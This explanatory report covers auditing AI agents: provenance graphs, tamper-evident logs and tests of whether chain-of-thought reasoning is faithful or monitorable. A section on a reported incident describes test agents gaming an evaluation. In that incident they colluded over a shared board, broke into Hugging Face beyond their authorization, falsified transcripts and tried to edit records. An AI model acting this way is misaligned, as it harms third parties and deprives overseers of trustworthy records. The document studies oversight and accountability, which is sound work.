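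In the shop's graph, a path leads to the email from all eight of the other entities, including the outgoing-mail rule, so all eight are candidates until someone judges support. Software can compute that list, but doing so doesn't narrow the search. Someone still has to read the items and decide which support the letter. Wang and colleagues want the standard for "support" fixed in advance, because two reviewers with different standards would draw different graphs.

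### What the harness can observe

When an agent reads a file, the harness carries out the read and can record it as a fact. But the harness doesn't carry out the step from a document to the choice it led to, so someone has to infer that link. Wang and colleagues therefore label every edge in the graph with its origin. An instrumented edge comes directly from the running software. An inferred edge is a later judgement by a person or a model. A declared edge is the agent's own statement, such as a citation in its answer. They consider declared edges the weakest, since an agent can cite a document that doesn't support its claim.

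The distinction matters most at the model call, which takes its whole context as input. As Wang and colleagues write, "a step may consume ten artifacts and depend on one". The second model call in the shop has five "used" edges, each of which means only that an item was in the prompt, so the customer's record and the storm notice look equally important.

An ordinary log of each step already contains the Use and Generate edges, and recording every token would not add a Depend-on edge. For an agent whose actions an auditor may have to reconstruct, Wang and colleagues recommend logging only at the level of steps and spending the money instead on the ability to rerun steps and an agreed procedure for judging support.

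Some automated decisions leave a better record. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) describes pipelines in which a model ranks chemical compounds and only some go on to a computationally demanding simulation. A record that task B followed task A doesn't show why the system chose B instead of C, so Alnasir asks for the model's version, its input, the rule or threshold, and the resulting branch. If the rule sends every compound that scores above 0.8 to the simulation, the score and threshold explain the branch, but they don't explain why the model gave that score. The shop's model wrote the address straight into the letter, so the harness had no separate score or threshold to record.

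A graph can also be large without being informative. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) shows that if a graph assumes each step used every earlier step, n steps produce n(n − 1)/2 edges and a longest chain of n − 1 edges. A run of 100 steps therefore has 4,950 edges, whatever the agent did. An agent that resends its full history with each model call produces a graph close to this if the harness records everything in the prompt as "used". Apart from the contents of its nodes, that graph would show little more than the length of the run.

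### Can anyone earn finer edges?

Information-flow tracking can help narrow down the edges in the graph by attaching labels to data that follow it as it moves. Wang and colleagues describe several systems that do this for agents. One of these, Fides, labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is, and enforces rules on the labels during the run. In the shop, it could label the shipping reply as containing other customers' data.

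Once the labelled text goes through the model, the tracker cannot determine which words of the draft came from which input, so to be safe it has to label the whole draft. That may be enough to stop the email, but it explains nothing beyond what was already known, that the shipping reply was in the prompt. NeuroTaint, another of these systems, tries to trace influence through summaries and inferences after the run. Its edges are more specific, but they are inferred, and the paper on it had not been peer reviewed when Wang and colleagues wrote.

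A shop can get finer edges that the harness observes by giving the model less to do. CaMeL separates control flow from data flow and restricts how outside data can affect the agent. Similarly, the shop could let the model write the letter with a blank for the address and have ordinary code fill it in from the customer's record. The harness could then record exactly where the address came from, because the model would not have chosen it. This works for addresses and payment amounts, but not for the decision to offer a voucher.

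The other way is to intervene. The shop removes one item from the prompt, runs the step again and compares the results. Wang and colleagues count one rerun for each candidate edge, which makes five for the second model call. Models often give different outputs for the same prompt, so in practice each test needs several runs.

Even then, the test can miss a real source. The address was in both the shipping reply and the first draft. If the shop removes only one of them, the model may copy the address from the other, so the letter stays the same and the removed item looks irrelevant. Removing both would expose the dependence, but five inputs give 31 possible combinations to remove, and a long run may have hundreds of inputs. Intervention is therefore most practical when the investigator already suspects a few items. It can then justify adding an edge that no log contains, although the edge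 shows only that the output depended on the item, not how the model used it.

### Letting a model draw the graph

If nobody can log the edges that reviewers want, a language model can read the log and propose them. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a system that does this for coding agents. It runs beside the agent without changing it, and it builds three layers:

- Trace Records are the messages, tool calls and results. Ordinary code extracts them from the session's transcript.
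- Evidence Nodes group records that belong together, such as a command and its output. Files, plots and tables get nodes of their own.
- Workflow Nodes group the evidence into phases, such as inspecting, executing, validating and claiming.

Six types of edge join the nodes: "frames", "uses", "produces", "informs", "checked_by" and "supports". A reviewer starts from the agent's final claim, follows the "supports" edges to a table or a test result, and opens the original record behind it.

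In the first of two case studies, an agent had to clean a file of hourly air-quality readings and describe how pollution changes over the day. Its script crashed because it needed an optional software package that was not installed. The agent patched the script, ran it again and checked the output. The graph linked the final claim to the report, the tables and the plot, and linked those to the crash, the repair and the successful rerun. It also put the table of missing readings next to the results, so a reviewer could check whether enough data supported the reported pattern.

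In the second, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks, to find a shortest path that visits given points in order. After the first version passed its tests, the agent checked how similar functions handle missing points, then added a guard and another test. The finished code contains a single function, and the agent reported one passing test run in its closing message, but the graph kept the two stages separate, so a reviewer could see which test covered which behaviour.

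The case studies show what a reviewer could do with the graph, but Kim and colleagues ran no experiment to test whether reviewers find more errors with it, and they did not measure how many edges were right. They also warn that everything above the Trace Records is an interpretation that is not fully deterministic. The same session might produce a different graph if it were processed again, and the choices behind the graph can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong". They call the graph an audit aid and keep the original records one click away, along with a log of how the system built the graph.

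Given that warning, people should read a "supports" edge in LEDGER as meaning that a model classified the evidence as justifying the claim. If the shop used such a system, the model might well draw a "supports" edge from the shipping reply to the sentence about 14 Mill Lane, because the address appears in the reply. The reviewer would catch the error only by opening the reply and noticing that it lists two parcels.

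### Do the recovered links carry information?

*auditable*, an open-source project from the University of Southern California, builds on Zhao's work. It stores a run as one graph with two layers. The execution layer records what ran and in what order, as any trace does, and the dependency layer records what each step relied on. Developers can use the graph before deployment to find the step a plan depends on most, during a run to recheck a decision, and afterwards to choose which step to review first.

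In the project's main example, an agent approved a payment of $2,083.20 to a supplier when the budget was large enough. Six days later the budget had fallen below that amount, so the software made the decision again with current figures and reversed the payment. This check is useful for finding out whether a payment is still justified, but it doesn't explain why the agent approved it. The software's built-in ledger is for demonstrations and tests, so a company would have to connect its own system for reversing payments.

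Zhao grades each dependency edge as observed, declared or inferred, and states that an observed edge records shared access to a resource, "not proven reliance". This is a weaker claim than the project page's promise to show "what each decision relied on". In one set of runs, for example, the trace doesn't show which database read an agent used when it changed a record, so the graph links the change to every earlier read. The label "declared" can also mislead when tools exchange data. Zhao uses it for edges that come from extra logging, which is fairly strong evidence, while Wang and colleagues use it for what the agent says about itself, which is the weakest kind of evidence in their graph.

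Zhao then tested whether the observed links help predict which runs fail. The baseline model used only the size of the run, measured by the number of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. A second model added four summaries of the dependency layer, such as the length of the longest chain. A third used the same summaries computed from an altered layer, in which each step kept its number of links but the links pointed to different earlier steps. The scores below are ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

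| Collection of runs | Run size only | With observed links | With counterfeit links |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench (customer service) | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.654 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 0.628 | 0.713 | 0.710 |
| SWE-Gym (coding) | 0.663 | 0.804 | 0.811 |
| OpenHands (coding) | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.693 |
| tau2-bench (customer service) | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.713 |
| AgentRewardBench (web) | 0.765 | 0.756 | 0.761 |

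The dependency layer improved prediction in three of the six collections, but counterfeit links did almost as well or better. Zhao had predicted that the real links would improve prediction more than the counterfeit ones, but after correction for multiple tests, they did not do so in any collection. In SWE-Gym, where the gain was largest, linking each step to the one before it scored 0.827, higher than the real links.

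The test could detect only some differences, because two of the four summaries cannot change when the links move. It also measured failure prediction, which differs from tracing an address, where a single correct link can be enough. But the experiment shows that a graph can improve a score even when its links point to the wrong steps. A vendor's claim that its graph predicts failures is therefore weak evidence that the graph shows what the agent relied on. The project's page also reports that, in failed runs with several agents, the faulty step was ranked among the top three in 61.4% of cases, against 51.6% for a guess based on position alone. That gain came from the execution layer, which needs no dependency edges.

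### No answer key for a whole run

Zhao notes that no large collection of agent runs has verified labels of what each step relied on. Similarly, Wang and colleagues find that none of the 25 entries in their benchmark catalogue covers the whole chain from evidence and tool results to memory, claims, actions and repairs. Existing labels cover one or two of the nine relations at a time. For example, document retrieval benchmarks label whether a source supports a claim, and some security benchmarks label whether untrusted data influenced an action.

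A complete answer key would be hard to write even with enough money, because one run can have several defensible graphs. Reviewers may disagree on whether an unnecessary document in the prompt counts as a dependency. Wang and colleagues suggest, as one option, scoring each edge separately and giving more weight to edges that more reviewers agree on. They also advise against a single accuracy figure for the whole graph, because anyone can check logged edges against the log, but inferred edges remain a matter of judgement.

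They identify two further gaps. The first is that few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as checking claims, finding faults and blocking unsafe actions. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because their comparison lists only each system's main use, so a system with several would look narrower than it is. The second is that they found no reported protection against later changes to the records in any of the systems they compare.

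These findings come from 71 works, which they collected by following citations from fifteen starting points, then screened and rated without an independent second rater. Seventeen of the 71 were preprints without peer review, and the unreviewed systems are concentrated in runtime enforcement and monitoring, where the gaps seemed largest. Their tables may also omit existing systems. Microsoft's toolkit, for example, is not in their comparison and advertises a tamper-evident record. Such a record can show that nobody has altered a "supports" edge since the software recorded it, but not that the edge was correct in the first place.

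## Can the record itself be trusted?

Suppose that the day after the complaint, someone at the shop edits the log so that the policy check at step 5 reads "allowed" instead of "blocked". The provenance graph would look as complete as before, because the software would draw it from the altered entry. Whether an auditor could notice the change depends on how the shop stores its log.

### Four levels of protection

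Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on a scale from 0 to 3:

- Level 0 (none): anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a sign.
- Level 1 (append-only): software can add entries but cannot delete or reorder them.
- Level 2 (hash-chained): each entry includes a hash that depends on the entry before it, so a change to one entry breaks the links after it.
- Level 3 (signed): entries also have digital signatures, which an outsider can check without relying on the system that wrote them.

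Few systems reach the higher levels of this scale. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues compared had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Speed is probably not the obstacle, since Aegis writes level 3 records with little delay.

An append-only log is only as reliable as the restriction on its storage. An administrator who can switch off that restriction, or copy everything except one entry into a new log, can change the record. A hash chain can make such changes detectable, but it doesn't prevent them.

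### A chain of four records

In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each record also depends on the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th record, h_(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous record, || joins the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. H is often SHA-256, which always outputs 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same output.

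A toy function is enough to show how the chain works, although it would be far too easy to cheat in practice. Let a number stand for each record, and let H multiply the previous hash by 31, add that number and keep the last three digits, starting from h_0 = 1. Four records from the shop's run then give these hashes:

| Record | Number | Stored hash | Hash after the edit to record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
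| 1. Shipping query | 212 | 243 | 243 |
| 2. Policy check, first draft blocked | 145 | 678 | 679 |
| 3. Employee approves second draft | 308 | 326 | 357 |
| 4. Email sent | 417 | 523 | 484 |

Changing "blocked" to "allowed" raises the number for record 2 from 145 to 146. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 679 where the log has 678, and the mismatch shows that someone changed the record.

An editor who understands the chain can also replace the last three stored hashes with 679, 357 and 484. The log is then consistent again, and an auditor who has only the file will find nothing wrong. To catch this edit, the auditor has to know that the chain used to end in 523. A copy of that number held by another organisation is called an anchor. This one number protects all four records because the last hash depends on everything before it.

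The layer also signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An employee who can edit the file but doesn't have the private key cannot sign the new hashes. But the shop has the key and could sign a rewritten log, so the signatures give a customer little protection if the shop is dishonest.

Neither the chain nor the signatures show whether someone has deleted records from the end of the log. If someone deletes record 4, the email is gone from the log, but the remaining three records still form a valid chain ending in 326, with valid signatures.

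| What happens | Chain alone | Chain with signatures | Chain with last hash held outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits record 2 and leaves the hashes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edits record 2 and recomputes the later hashes | Missed | Detected, unless the editor has the key | Detected |
| Someone deletes record 4 | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The layer never records the approval | Missed | Missed | Missed |
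| The layer records the approval wrongly | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The anchor also has to exist before the change. If the shop sends its latest hash to an outside service every hour, on the hour, the record of the email sent at 14:06 has no outside protection until 15:00. If someone deletes that record at 14:30, the deletion won't conflict with any anchor.

Hashing can't fix the problems in the last two rows. If the layer never records the approval, the chain contains only the other three records, ends in 435 and is still valid. A chain would also be valid if the logging software had discarded events because its queue was full. If the layer records that the employee approved the second draft when the first was still on the screen, the chain protects that mistake from later correction. A valid chain with an outside anchor shows that nobody has changed the records since the anchor, but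 not that the log is complete or that its entries were true when the layer wrote them.

### An audit trail for the model's whole life

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) presents a design based on a chain of this kind. In one scenario, a bank's assistant recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. The bank needs to know which model version gave the advice, which prompt template was in use, and who approved the release. At many companies, these details are spread over configuration files, test records and emails.

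In this design, small pieces of code in the training, deployment and serving software send a record whenever something relevant happens. Employees add approvals, exceptions to the rules and formal statements through a separate form, which asks for the person responsible and the reason. The store links all these records in one hash chain. Auditors can verify the chain, select every record about one model or deployment, and export those records as evidence.

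Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version in Python. It computes each hash with SHA-256 and uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash for the first record. A verification function recomputes the chain from the log file and reports how many records it checked and where the first mismatch occurred.

Ojewale and colleagues write that recomputing the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. But it can rule out truncation only if the auditor also knows how the log should end. A function that receives only the file would accept the shop's shortened log and report three valid records. Ojewale and colleagues mention anchoring the log in an outside timestamping or transparency service as an option, but detecting truncation requires something of this kind.

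The library also records little of what the model produced. For each request, the serving component stores hashes of the request and the response, the response time, and at most a short preview of the text, so nobody could search the log for 14 Mill Lane. Nian and colleagues point out that the trail follows the life of a model, not the run of an agent. It has events for the start of fine-tuning or the end of a deployment, but none for tool calls, retries or handovers. The shop could use it to find out which version of the model was live when the email went out.

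Ojewale and colleagues write that audit trails provide traceability "but not causal explanation". In their mortgage case, the bank can look up versions, settings and approvals, but must still analyse its logs and interview staff to understand why the customer received that advice. An approval also contains only what the approver chose to write. If an employee enters "tests passed" without looking at the tests, the chain will preserve those words and the employee's name.

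### Attestations and receipts

A more recent proposal deals with single agent runs and the events that a log leaves out. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) divides the recording among everyone involved. It is an internet draft from May 2026, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft has no official standing and expires on 19 November 2026.

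In this design, the user's software records requests and approvals, the agent records its actions and any tasks it hands over, and each outside service records the requests it receives. Another type of record tracks permission changes during the run, such as when a user approves something the agent could not do before. Every request carries shared identifiers so that an auditor can join records from different organisations.

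Separate records offer some protection against omissions. If the shop's log lacks the email because someone deleted it or the layer never saw it, the mail service would still have its own record, and an auditor who compared the two would find the gap. This works only for events that involve a second party. If the agent read a customer's file on the shop's own server and did nothing with it, there might be no other record to compare.

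A record can come with two kinds of evidence, an attestation and a receipt. An attestation supports a claim about where the record came from. The weakest form is the agent's own signature. In a stronger form, the machine provides evidence of which software was running, and in what configuration, when it produced the record, and a separate verifier checks that evidence. A receipt comes from a transparency log, an append-only register that a different organisation can run. It confirms that a record with exactly this content existed when someone registered it. The log must also give every auditor the same history, so its operator cannot show one version to a regulator and another to a customer.

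The receipt serves the same purpose as the outside anchor in the four-record example. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want important records registered before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as the network allows, to keep the unprotected period short. But a receipt for the shop's approval record would prove only that the record existed at, say, 14:05. An attestation could also show that the approved recording software was running at the time. The receipt and the attestation would both still be valid if that software had recorded the wrong draft.

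Registration also creates a privacy problem, because agents' records contain a lot of customer data. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest registering a hash and keeping the text elsewhere under stricter control. Even then, the receipt reveals that an interaction took place and when.

### Keeping the recorder out of reach

Kuehlewind and Birkholz also require the store to be logically separate from the agent whose actions it records. An agent's own records may be useful to its developers, but outsiders have no reason to accept them as proof. An agent that can run code can change entries or stop the recorder if the log is on a machine it can write to. If the agent can read the signing key, its false entries will have valid signatures.

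Moving the log to another machine helps protect it, but the log can still receive false information. The draft therefore has tools and services record each request as they receive it, rather than relying on the agent's report. In the shop, the mail service would record the recipient and text it received. The agent's own statement that it had sent "the approved reply" would be separate, weaker evidence.

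Separating an agent from its recorder takes time and effort, and the draft allows one host to run both. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this makes collusion between the two possible, and they recommend an independent recorder or registration in a transparency log to limit the risk. They list three problems that their design does not solve: a service that refuses to record what happened, collusion among all the operators, and a model whose goals differ from those its developers intended. In the shop's case, the second problem would arise if the shop, its mail provider and the operator of the register all agreed on a false history.

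### When only the text is left

Sometimes the auditor has no log. When someone copies an agent's answer into a report, for example, the text loses its connection to the run that produced it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with implicit execution tracing, a method that hides information about a text's author in the text itself.

A language model chooses each token from a list of candidates with different scores. In this method, every agent has a secret key. The key and the preceding tokens determine which scores rise slightly and which fall. Readers don't notice the difference, but a long enough passage contains more of the favoured tokens than chance would produce. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the text, checks which key fits best at each point, and marks a boundary where the best-fitting key changes.

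The researchers tested the method on conversations among four to six agents, arranged in chains, stars and trees. It attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. Language models that had to guess from the text alone got at most 32.1% right. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to the task, reached 74.4% to 84.2%, so much of the benefit comes from having any hidden signal. In a separate test with a small model, the signal had no significant effect on how well agents solved arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

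A harder test used transcripts of failed runs to identify which agent had caused the failure. With the agents' names removed, the analysis identified the right agent in 21.51% to 24.45% of cases when it used the hidden signal, depending on the procedure, and in 0% to 4.17% without it. Accuracy with the signal was much lower than the 82% to 87% because it is harder to determine who was at fault than who wrote a passage. Even with the names in place, the same procedures were right in only 33% to 54% of cases.

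The method also requires every agent to add its signal while it writes, and heavy rewriting gradually removes that signal. Nian and colleagues did not test the method against deliberate attempts to erase or forge the signal. A company that rents its model may be unable to use the method, because it requires adjusting the token scores during generation. In a larger version of the shop, the signal might show which agent wrote the sentence about 14 Mill Lane, but not where that agent got the address. *Auditable Agents* notes that this kind of recovery cannot check whether an agent followed a policy, nor can it repair a record after someone has tampered with it.

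### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers then tried to work out what had happened, mostly from the agents' own records. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and how far they trust them.

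The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages in a software repository that all the agents used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

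Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They had agreed on two days at the end of July, and OpenAI invited them back for two more visits in August, mainly to fill gaps in the data. They received 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model for their analysis. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved.

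The records had weaknesses of every kind discussed so far. For the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search was likely to miss agents that read the message board but stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board in any way, including some transcripts the researchers already had.

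To check how complete this collection was, the researchers then picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but many transcripts had small gaps, so they could see only a little over 90% of it. The check was possible because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately, much as Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose. It could not cover messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, which the researchers believe were a small minority.

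The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. They gave only an approximate start and end for each run, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the rest with the time and computing power available. On their second visit, the researchers worked out approximate times themselves. Hundreds of agents were active at once, so the researchers needed those times to see which agent had an idea first and which ones copied it. Ordinary tracing software would have recorded the time of each action automatically.

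Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The researchers also found attempts to edit or delete messages on the board. They saw none succeed and thought it unlikely that any had made an important difference, but they could not rule it out. If another system had stored a hash of each message as it appeared, they could have checked whether any had been changed or deleted.

### What the reasoning text added

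A log of actions would have recorded agents finding passwords and access keys, uploading malicious files to Hugging Face and copying private data. A reader would naturally conclude that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. This was also OpenAI's first explanation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The agents' written reasoning suggested a different main motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any of their tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so many joined the attack hoping to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. The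 attack resulted largely from a mistaken belief, which nobody could have learned from a list of tool names and times.

An action log with complete tool-call arguments would have revealed some of this, because the agents sent their messages through tool calls and some of the messages mentioned the supposed check. Only the reasoning contained each agent's own account of why it joined.

The researchers had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%, though the two motives were often hard to separate. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

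The reasoning also showed that many agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one of them wrote. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so. An action log would not distinguish them from agents that never considered it. This evidence shows what the agents wrote, which may differ from what made them act.

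### Who could check the investigators?

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three researchers could not read them all. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and the agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues call this reliance on AI agents one of the main limits of their work. The AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, often failed to highlight what mattered most, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk described the analysis as "very credulous" in The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

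GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of roles, because it was the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected them. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but nobody could have read that much material in six days. The researchers say they are less sure of their conclusions than they would be about a simpler incident.

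Readers of the published report can check even less. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the researchers had to paraphrase the rest of the more than one hundred in the private version. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but they add in a footnote that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction.

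Critics objected to these terms. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had dictated the conditions, restricted the investigation to the week of the attack and let the researchers in for only a few days. Formally, the period began on 26 June, but almost all the data dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using during training since May, or their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI's own report covers the full two months in less depth, but the researchers' task did not include checking it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also cites the six days on site and the reliance on AI analysts as reasons not to treat the study as complete.

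The objection is only partly convincing when applied to what the agents did that week. The researchers' access to the records improved with each visit, and they could test for themselves how much was missing. Some terms for outside assessors have since changed. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, an agreement from November 2026 lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

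The restrictions mattered more for explaining why the agents did it. The Decoder reports that METR had called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data. In this investigation, the main model was unavailable and its training was out of scope. The researchers therefore could not put an agent back in the same situation, tell it that nobody would read its transcript, and see whether it still joined the attack.

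## Does the agent's written reasoning show why it acted?

Suppose the provider of the shop's model releases the model's written reasoning and the harness stores it. The log now contains this text just before the first draft: "The shipping reply lists two parcels. The one out for delivery must be the customer's. I will say that it is on its way to 14 Mill Lane." This seems to explain why the model quoted the wrong parcel, which the provenance graph could not do. Whether the manager should believe the explanation depends on how well the text reflects the computation that produced the letter.

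Researchers call an agent's written reasoning faithful if it shows why the agent acted. They distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader of the text can detect or predict something about the model's behaviour. The reader, called a monitor, is often another language model, because agents write far more than people can check.

The shop's log could have either property without the other. If the model chose the address because it assumed that the parcel out for delivery was the customer's, the text is faithful. But a monitor with no record of where the customer's parcel was might raise no alarm, because the reasoning looks sensible. If the model instead copied the last address in the shipping reply, and the assumption about delivery played no part, the text would be unfaithful. It would still show that 14 Mill Lane was going into the letter, so a monitor that compared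 the address with the customer's record could stop the email.

### Two properties, two kinds of evidence

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) give testable definitions of both properties. A reasoning step is faithful if the model's activations represent the step's content and that representation contributes to the output. A behaviour is monitorable by a given monitor if that monitor detects it more accurately than a simple baseline does on new cases.

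In one of their studies, the open model DeepSeek-14B checked code samples for security flaws. The researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with the written step in which the model identifies a flaw. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random signals changed it in 5 to 11. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), so it is modest evidence that the written step corresponded to something that affected the verdict.

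The monitor was a jury of three OpenAI models, which saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. It graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human grade in 42% of cases, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched it in 53%. Across the three models tested, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

In one of these cases, the model wrote that null characters, which mark the end of text in the C language, would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The jury accepted this claim, but two human reviewers rejected it because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The reviewers had the same material as the jury and agreed with each other moderately well, so the jury's competence was probably the problem.

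The other study added a misleading endorsement to exam questions. In one example, the model correctly chose an answer about pilgrimages when asked about a speech by Pope Urban II. When the prompt added that a "Stanford professor" favoured an answer about trade routes, the model switched to that one. A monitor correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced sample as changed or unchanged. Most of the reasoning texts (73%) mentioned the endorsement, but seven attempts to locate its effect inside the model failed, so nobody could check whether the texts described that effect accurately.

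Neither study fully separates the two properties. The security study did not establish that the reasoning was faithful, and the exam study neither verified faithfulness nor showed that it was absent. The monitor's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because a rule that checked only the final answer would have scored the same. The studies do support Li and colleagues' narrower claim that a good result for one property does not replace a test of the other.

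Some developers use "faithful" in another sense. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's reasoning and repairs faulty steps before the agent acts. The paper calls a step unfaithful when the available evidence doesn't sufficiently support it, and measures the share of such steps. This is useful quality control, but reasoning can omit what caused the model to act even if every step is supported. A buyer whose supplier promises "faithful reasoning" should ask which sense the supplier means.

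### Changing a step and running the model again

Doubts about written reasoning predate agents. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) found that a model could justify an answer plausibly without mentioning a cue in the prompt that had influenced it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length could also use a hint without mentioning it. Both studies changed the prompt and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the change. Researchers can also edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

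Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, does this in four stages:

1. The agent answers a question q. The software stores its reasoning as a series of steps, s₁ to sₙ, along with the answer a.
2. A second model rewrites one step so that it contradicts the original, for example by reversing its logic or negating a premise.
3. The agent continues from the altered step, writes new versions of the later steps and gives a new answer, a*.
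4. A judge model rates the similarity S of the two answers from 0 to 1.

The score is φ = 1 − S(a, a*), where S is the similarity between the answers before and after the alteration. The score is 0 if the answer stays the same and approaches 1 as the answers diverge. Khanzadeh counts a violation when S exceeds a set threshold even though the alteration was strong enough that it should have changed the answer.

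The experiment used an agent based on GPT-4o, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, and reversed the logic of the first step.

| Type of question | Mean score φ | Mean similarity S | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 0.938 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 0.970 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 0.671 | 20% |

In one audit, the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause global warming, but its final answer was almost identical to the original. The similarity was 0.9698, which gives a score of about 0.03. Khanzadeh concludes that such reasoning is "Reasoning Theater", which the agent writes while its answer comes from what the model learned in training.

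The amount of evidence behind these figures is unclear. The paper describes a set of 500 questions, but its discussion and conclusion refer to 30 audited reasoning texts with an overall violation rate of 76.7%. The rates in the table cannot come from only 30 texts, because a rate that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 texts and one that rounds to 92% requires at least 12 more, for a total of 35. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and Khanzadeh leaves open whether models that reason for longer would do better.

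### What an unchanged answer can mean

An unchanged answer could mean that the written reasoning is theatre, but it could also mean that the agent corrected the planted error in writing, which is less troubling. The test lets the agent write new steps after the error, and Khanzadeh reports that it often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its usual answer. Those later steps may determine the answer. If they do, the reasoning matters a great deal, but the test still gives it a score near zero.

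General knowledge and science questions make this likely, because the model learned the answer in training and can identify the planted step as false. The shop's parcels are a better test, since their locations weren't in any model's training data. The manager could replace the second sentence in the log with "The one at the depot must be the customer's", let the model continue, and read the letter and the new reasoning.

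| New reasoning | Parcel in the letter | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the altered sentence | At the depot | The sentence can influence the letter |
| Accepts the altered sentence | On its way to 14 Mill Lane | The model ignored the sentence |
| Argues against the altered sentence | On its way to 14 Mill Lane | The later reasoning may have decided the letter |

The manager could further separate the last two cases by making the model write the letter immediately after the altered sentence, leaving no room for a correction. Li and colleagues also suggest edits and truncations to test whether an answer depends on the stated reasoning. As with removing items from a prompt, the altered and unaltered versions each need several runs for comparison.

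If the letter changed, that would show that the model responds to a sentence in its context, as it would to a user's instruction. But the original sentence might still have been a poor account of the original choice.

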